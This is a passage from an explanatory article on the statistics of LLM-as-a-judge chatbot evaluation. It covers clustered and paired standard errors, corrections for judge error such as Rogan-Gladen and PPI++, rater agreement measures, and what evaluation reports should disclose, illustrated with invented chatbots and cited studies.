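SE² = (1/*n*²) · Σ_c (Σᵢ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*))²,

where *n* is the number of verdicts, *s̄* is their average, and the inner sum covers the verdicts in conversation *c*. If those verdicts tend to go the same way, their deviations from the average add up instead of cancelling out, and the margin widens. On three standard tests with related questions, Miller found that the clustered errors were 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times as large as the ordinary ones.

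Grouping verdicts by conversation is sometimes too narrow. ProactBench's 198 conversations are variations on 25 situations, so it would be safer to group its verdicts by situation.

### Pairing and repeated runs

A and B replied at the same 600 moments, and a hard moment is usually hard for both. Comparing them moment by moment removes some of this shared variation. If *r* is the correlation between their scores, the standard error of the difference is given by

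SE² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · *r* · SE_A · SE_B.

If the evaluator treats A and B as separate samples, the margin of error on B's 5-point lead is about 7 points. If the evaluator instead pairs their scores, and the correlation between them is *r* = 0.6, the margin shrinks to 4.5 points and the lead is statistically significant. The evaluator can pair results by scenario even when each chatbot has its own conversation with a simulated user.

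Chatbots also give different replies on different runs, and the split-request experiments showed how large those differences can be. Running each item several times and averaging the results reduces this noise. In Miller's example of pass-or-fail questions with evenly spread difficulty, a second run cuts the variance by a third and four runs cut it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Counting four runs of 600 moments as 2,400 independent verdicts would make the margin of error much too small.

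Miller advises against turning down the randomness in the chatbot's replies instead, because this changes the behaviour the evaluator is trying to measure and can increase the variance between questions.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

So far, the calculation has treated the judge's verdicts as correct. Suppose that the judge passes a share *q*₁ of the truly good replies and rejects a share *q*₀ of the truly bad ones. If the true pass rate is θ, the judge passes θ · *q*₁ of all replies correctly and (1 − θ) · (1 − *q*₀) by mistake. The observed pass rate is the total:

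*p* = θ · *q*₁ + (1 − θ) · (1 − *q*₀).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models.

If the judge passes 80% of A's good replies and rejects 90% of its bad ones, A's true pass rate is (0.40 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.70, or 42.9%. Suppose B's bad replies are more persuasive, and the judge rejects only 80% of them. B's true pass rate is then (0.45 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.60, or 41.7%. The correction therefore puts A ahead of B, although the judge passed 45% of B's replies and only 40% of A's.

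This correction works only if the evaluator measures the judge's error rates separately for each chatbot. Applying A's rates to B would give B a corrected score of 50%, which widens its false lead from 5 points to 7.

The correction rests on several assumptions:

- People's labels count as the truth.
- The judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the labelled replies as on the test replies. It may be less reliable on unstated needs than on stated requests, so labels for one can't stand in for the other.
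- The labelled sample and the test sample are independent, a condition that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses in deriving the estimate's uncertainty.
- The judge does better than chance, so that *q*₁ + *q*₀ is greater than 1.

The two samples don't need to have the same share of good replies, so an evaluator can reuse labels from an earlier pilot in which the same chatbot did much better or worse.

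### The cost of a small human sample

The error rates are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected score as roughly

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² · *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ² · *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1)²,

where *n* is the number of independent test verdicts, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of good and bad replies that people have labelled. For A and B, *n* is 375 because of the grouping.

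If people have labelled 50 good and 50 bad replies from each chatbot, the margins of error are about 12 points for A and 16 for B. A's corrected lead is 1.2 points, with a margin of error of 18 points even after pairing. The evaluation therefore gives no real evidence that either chatbot is better, and the reversal is mainly a reason to distrust the original ranking.

Judging more conversations would barely reduce the margin on the difference, because about five sixths of the remaining variance comes from the human labels. With ten times as many labels, the margin would fall to about 9 points.

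The judge may also not be needed at all. If people labelled 100 randomly chosen test replies from A, the pass rate from those labels alone would have a margin of about 10 points, compared with 12 points with the judge. Lee and colleagues compared seven judge models on Chatbot Arena votes, and none was accurate enough for the corrected score to beat using the human labels directly. Stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer, and on AlpacaEval even the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

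They tested their intervals on real votes by estimating the win rates of six older models, using a tenth of the votes to measure GPT-4.1-mini's errors. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95–99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

Another method, prediction-powered inference, makes better use of human labels on a random sample of the test replies:

estimate = (people's pass rate on the sample) + λ · (judge's pass rate on the full test − judge's pass rate on the sample).

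In the refined version, PPI++, the evaluator chooses the weight λ to minimise the estimate's variance. If the judge is poor, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies on people's labels. The method can be biased when the labelled replies have a different mix of good and bad from the replies being evaluated, as the pilot's labelled replies might.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested both methods on exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge models were much worse at recognising Gemma's wrong answers than Qwen's, and they also rejected some of its right ones:

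| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −11.5 points |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Correcting with shared rates made the error far worse, and the confidence intervals still excluded zero. With separate rates, the interval for Mistral Large ran from −63.5 to +52.8, too wide to be useful. Only PPI++ got the direction of the lead right, but it exaggerated the size.

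Fiedler recommends checking *q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1 for each model before trusting any comparison. With Mistral Large as the judge, it was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. The models judged were small and answering exam questions, so the size of the errors won't carry over to conversations, but a judge can still be less accurate on one chatbot than another wherever that chatbot's mistakes are harder to spot.

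The evaluator can account for both the judge's errors and the grouping with a bootstrap, which means redrawing the data at random thousands of times and recalculating the result each time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for reviews of scientific papers, redrawing whole papers along with the judge's error rates. For chatbots A and B, the evaluator would redraw whole conversations and keep the two chatbots' replies together.

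### When people disagree about the right verdict

All of these corrections need human labels, so it matters how well people agree. Raw agreement can be misleading when nearly every reply gets the same verdict. Cohen's kappa allows for agreement by chance, as in the studies of user feedback. Krippendorff's alpha does something similar but also works with more than two people, missing labels and graded scales:

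α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

On a graded scale, a measure of agreement can treat pass versus fail as a bigger disagreement than pass versus partial pass. In the invented table below, two people each grade 100 replies, and their ten disagreements split evenly.

| What they grade | Both pass | Both fail | Disagree | Raw agreement | Kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
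| Stated request | 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Unasked help | 2 | 88 | 10 | 90% | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Useful unasked help is rare in this example, so two graders who each failed almost every reply would agree 87% of the time by chance. At least one of them passed 12 replies, but both passed only two of those.

This also happens with real judges. In *ES-MemEval* (2026), a test of emotional-support chatbots, a judge model matched people's ratings exactly in 70% of cases for one version of a chatbot and 86.7% for another, but kappa was 0.57 for the first version and 0.19 for the second. People had rated nearly all the second version's replies highly, so the ratings varied little. Because a low kappa can come from a lack of variation as well as from a poor judge, it's best to publish the raw counts with it.

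People usually agree closely when questions have definite answers. Six experts reached an alpha of 0.87 on the mostly objective questions in *RouterWorld* (2026), while Harfi and colleagues report 0.69 for people grading ProactBench. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen had five people compare each chatbot reply with one a professional scriptwriter had written. All five agreed on only about a quarter of the items, and the average kappa was 0.33.

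In one published example, a person was choosing a car. The chatbot replied with a numbered list of questions about passengers, fuel, budget and so on, and one rater called this an unreasonable way to continue. Another reader might think a good salesperson would ask exactly those questions.

Careful readers can still disagree. In the packing example, a reader who once had furniture stuck between two homes would probably welcome a warning about the two days. Another might assume that the woman has arranged storage and find the warning patronising. Nothing in the conversation shows which of them is right. *Ask or Answer* (2026) found a similar pattern in conversations about health misinformation, where human raters agreed least, both with each other and with the judge model, on how well a reply was grounded in the person's own situation.

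A majority vote treats the winning side of a three-to-two split as the correct answer, which hides the disagreement. It can also make a judge look better than people. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers often compare the judge with the pooled human label but compare people with one another's individual ratings, which are noisier. They instead compared each person's ratings with the median of the others' ratings.

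On three sets of software texts, the best judges from earlier studies fell below this human standard overall, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 brought no consistent improvement. He and colleagues also found that a held-out person could seem better than other people on the most disputed items, just because of how those items were selected. Some judges had shown the same apparent advantage. The texts were items such as code summaries, not conversations, but comparing judges with people on the most disputed items would be just as unfair for unstated needs.

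An evaluator can keep every rater's label and report how many raters passed each reply. If the raters split evenly on a reply, asking actual users is a better next step than hiring another rater.

### Judge models on long conversations

The tests for position and length bias on MT-Bench used short exchanges. In a long conversation, the judge also has to find the turn where something went wrong. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built pairs of conversations about the same document and put one deliberate flaw in one conversation of each pair. A judge got credit only if it identified the worse conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw.

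The 21 judges' scores varied widely on an Elo-style scale, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1,959 and gpt-oss-20b at 762. According to the fitted model, if gpt-oss-20b had a 1% chance of getting a pair completely right, Gemini would have about a 91% chance.

The weakest judges tended to label any flaw as evasion. They underreported how often chatbots failed to ask a clarifying question by about 15 percentage points. A developer who relied on such a judge would underestimate how often a chatbot guesses instead of asking.

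Tang and colleagues also found that four rewritten prompts didn't bring Claude Opus 4.7 up to the level of the older Opus 4.6, so changing the judge may work better than continuing to adjust its prompt. GPT-5.5 ranked second when it generated the conversations, but seventh when Opus 4.7 generated them. The flaws are synthetic, and the researchers found wrong or ambiguous labels in 17 of the 120 pairs they checked by hand.

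Agreement between the judge and people also varies with the type of score. On ToolTurns, Gholami and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.68 on whether the chatbot had completed the task, but 0.53 on the quality of the dialogue.

A judge can also notice a problem that the final score doesn't reflect. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their company's ordering assistant for a Singapore coffee brand. In one simulated conversation, the customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and tells the assistant to confirm the order anyway. A safe assistant would check the cart for dairy before confirming the order.

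The automatic check caught two of the nine recurring problems that human reviewers found in one batch of conversations. In a larger batch of 100, it flagged nothing, while people confirmed 23 defects.

The judge detected more of the problems than the paper's title suggests. In 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. Of these, 114 concerned order confirmations or the contents of the cart, and the judge filed 113 of them under "brand voice" because its rubric had no suitable category. The pass/fail check didn't use the judge's scores and failed a conversation only if the assistant stopped responding or broke a fixed rule.

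No statistical correction can repair a check that never reports a failure, because *q*₀ = 0 and *q*₁ = 1 make the formula divide by zero. Zhang and colleagues found the cause of the problem by comparing the judge's notes with its scores and checking the code that decided whether a conversation passed.

### What an average hides

Two more invented chatbots, C and D, both average 72 out of 100. C scores 72 in every conversation. D scores 80 in 90% of conversations and zero in the other 10%, perhaps because it sometimes makes up a customs rule. D has the higher median, but someone who uses it for ten separate tasks has a 65% chance of at least one complete failure. C is the safer choice for conversations about medication or money.

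An evaluator can report how often a chatbot fails seriously, using a definition of failure written in advance. Measuring rare failures takes a large sample. Even if an evaluator sees none in 200 conversations, the true rate could be about 1.5%.

Averages over different kinds of task cause similar problems, as TurnFlow's results for separate categories showed.

For A and B, suppose that people also scored the stated request once in each of the 200 conversations. They then checked 200 matched conversations in which the user had already dealt with the need, and recorded whether the chatbot raised it anyway. The invented results, with 95% margins, are:

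| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated-need success | 88% ± 5 | 87% ± 5 |
| Unstated-need success, corrected for judge error | 43% ± 12 | 42% ± 16 |
| Unwelcome interventions | 9% ± 4 | 24% ± 6 |

The only clear difference is in the last row, and it favours A. It may also explain B's original lead. If B makes suggestions at almost every opportunity and the judge accepts too many of them, B's raw score will be too high.

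### What to disclose

A report on a test like this should include:

- stated-need success, unstated-need success and unwelcome interventions as separate figures, each with its margin of error
- the numbers of situations, conversations, verdicts and repeated runs, and how the margins allow for grouping
- the paired difference between chatbots, with its own margin
- the judge model's exact version and instructions, and its error rates for each chatbot
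- raw and corrected scores, with the method of correction and the number of human labels behind it
- how often people agreed, as raw counts and as kappa or alpha, and how many items divided them
- the share of conversations with a serious failure
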